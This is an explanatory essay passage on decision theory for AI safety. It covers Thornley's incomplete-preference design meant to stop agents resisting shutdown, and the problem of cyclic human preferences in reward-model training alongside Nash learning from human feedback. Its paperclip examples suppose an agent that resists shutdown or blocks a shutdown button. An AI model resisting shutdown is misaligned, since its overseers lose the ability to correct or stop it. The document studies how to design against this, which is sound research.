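If sure-loss arguments showed that every capable agent must have complete preferences, it would be pointless to try to train one with incomplete preferences. EJT's reply to the money pump for incomplete preferences therefore leaves open the design that Thornley later proposed. The aim is an agent that is useful but doesn't resist shutdown, even if its goals turn out to be bad.

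Thornley would train the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent brings about before it is shut down, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer making three paperclips to making two if it runs for the same time in both cases, but not if the times differ.

The design also requires a principle about lotteries, which Thornley introduces with an ice cream shop. A customer will get a free ice cream in a flavour decided by a wheel, and she has no preference between any two flavours. If the seller offers to make one flavour more likely for a dollar, she should refuse. In general, an agent that has no preference between several lotteries should not give anything up to shift probability from one to another.

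If the bribe left the chance of each flavour unchanged, stochastic dominance alone would require her to refuse. Thornley's principle also covers bribes that change the chances. This difference matters in an example with an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
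| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because doing so gives the agent one more paperclip at each trajectory length and it has no preference between lengths. Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the choice, because showing that allowing shutdown is better would require pairing the 90% chance of a long trajectory under resistance with long trajectories under allowing shutdown, which have only a 10% chance.

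Dominance reasoning can go wrong when an act changes how likely the outcomes are. In an example of James Joyce's, a stranger asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner returns to a broken windshield or an intact one, he would rather not have paid. He should still pay if paying makes a broken windshield much less likely. Thornley answers that the owner prefers having an intact windshield and $10 less to having a broken one, whereas the agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory.

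The agent never resists shutdown when resisting uses resources that it could spend on its goals at every length. Thornley thinks this condition holds in almost all situations. An exception would be an agent building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site happens to be convenient. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by accident.

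This argument does not use stochastic dominance as a premise, but the design has the same implication in cases of opaque sweetening. Suppose one option gives a short trajectory if a fair coin lands heads and a long one if it lands tails. Another option gives a long trajectory on heads and a short one on tails, plus an extra paperclip either way. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the outcomes of the two options. It still has to choose the option with the extra paperclip, because that option is better at each length and the two lengths remain equally likely. Statewise Maximality would permit the agent to lack a preference for that option.

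Cycles would cause more trouble for the design than gaps do. To extend the agent's lack of preference from trajectories to lotteries, Thornley assumes acyclicity and negative dominance, among other conditions. The argument that the agent will be useful assumes transitivity, and all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among lotteries over trajectories of any one length. Those axioms rule out cyclic preferences among stamps that come with trajectories of the same length. The design therefore gives up completeness but keeps most of the rest of expected utility theory.

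When one option does better at some lengths and another does better at others, the agent compares them by adding up each option's expected utilities across lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent managing a bank account can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. If each dollar counts equally at both lengths, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

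But ignoring the chances can lose the agent money. If it could earn $4 now or $5 at the next step, earning now would score 4 + 4 = 8 and investing would score 0 + 5 = 5, so it would take the $4, although investing earns $4.95 on average. Developers could reduce this loss by training the agent to give more weight to the longer trajectory, but they would have to choose the weights in advance. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that whether this tax is justified depends on how serious resistance to shutdown turns out to be.

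*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences and learns about them from signals. Each act includes an instruction to shut down or keep running. One requirement is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the rest of the act do not depend on each other. Stating this condition does not require stochastic dominance.

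### Training on comparisons that run in a circle

Cycles can also enter AI training through human feedback. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They usually then fit a reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

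Scores can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose people choose answer A over B 80% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. As in the voting paradox, this can happen even if every individual's preferences are transitive. If the data include each pair equally often, A gets the highest score because it wins 60% of its comparisons, while C wins 50% and B wins 40%. A model that maximises the score will always answer A, although most people prefer C to A.

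In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a method that avoids scoring single answers. It trains a model to predict the result of each comparison between answers, then searches for a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each answer) that no other policy beats more than half the time. Later methods search for the same kind of policy through self-play, which compares a model's answers with each other.

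For these three answers, the unbeaten policy gives A and B with probability 1/5 each and C with probability 3/5. The table shows how often it wins, counting a comparison between two identical answers as half a win.

| Opponent | When the policy gives A (1/5) | When it gives B (1/5) | When it gives C (3/5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Always B | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
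| Always C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

This is the unbeaten mixture from SSB theory, with each answer's margin of victory as its score. These methods usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so the result is only close to this mixture. The guarantee depends on the model answering at random. If a developer sets it to always give its most probable answer, it will always answer C, and a model that always answers B will beat it 60% of the time.

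Nash learning treats policies as lotteries and compares answers drawn independently from each, so two policies with the same probabilities always tie. It therefore keeps the half of stochastic dominance that says such policies are equally good, and gives up the half that says a policy is better if its answer is preferred in every case. Suppose a random number from 1 to 3 determines what two policies answer. The first answers A, B or C, and the second answers C, A or B, respectively. When both use the same number, people prefer the second policy's answer 60%, 80% or 60% of the time, about 67% on average. When each uses its own number, each policy wins half the time. A user who sees a single answer can't tell which policy produced it.
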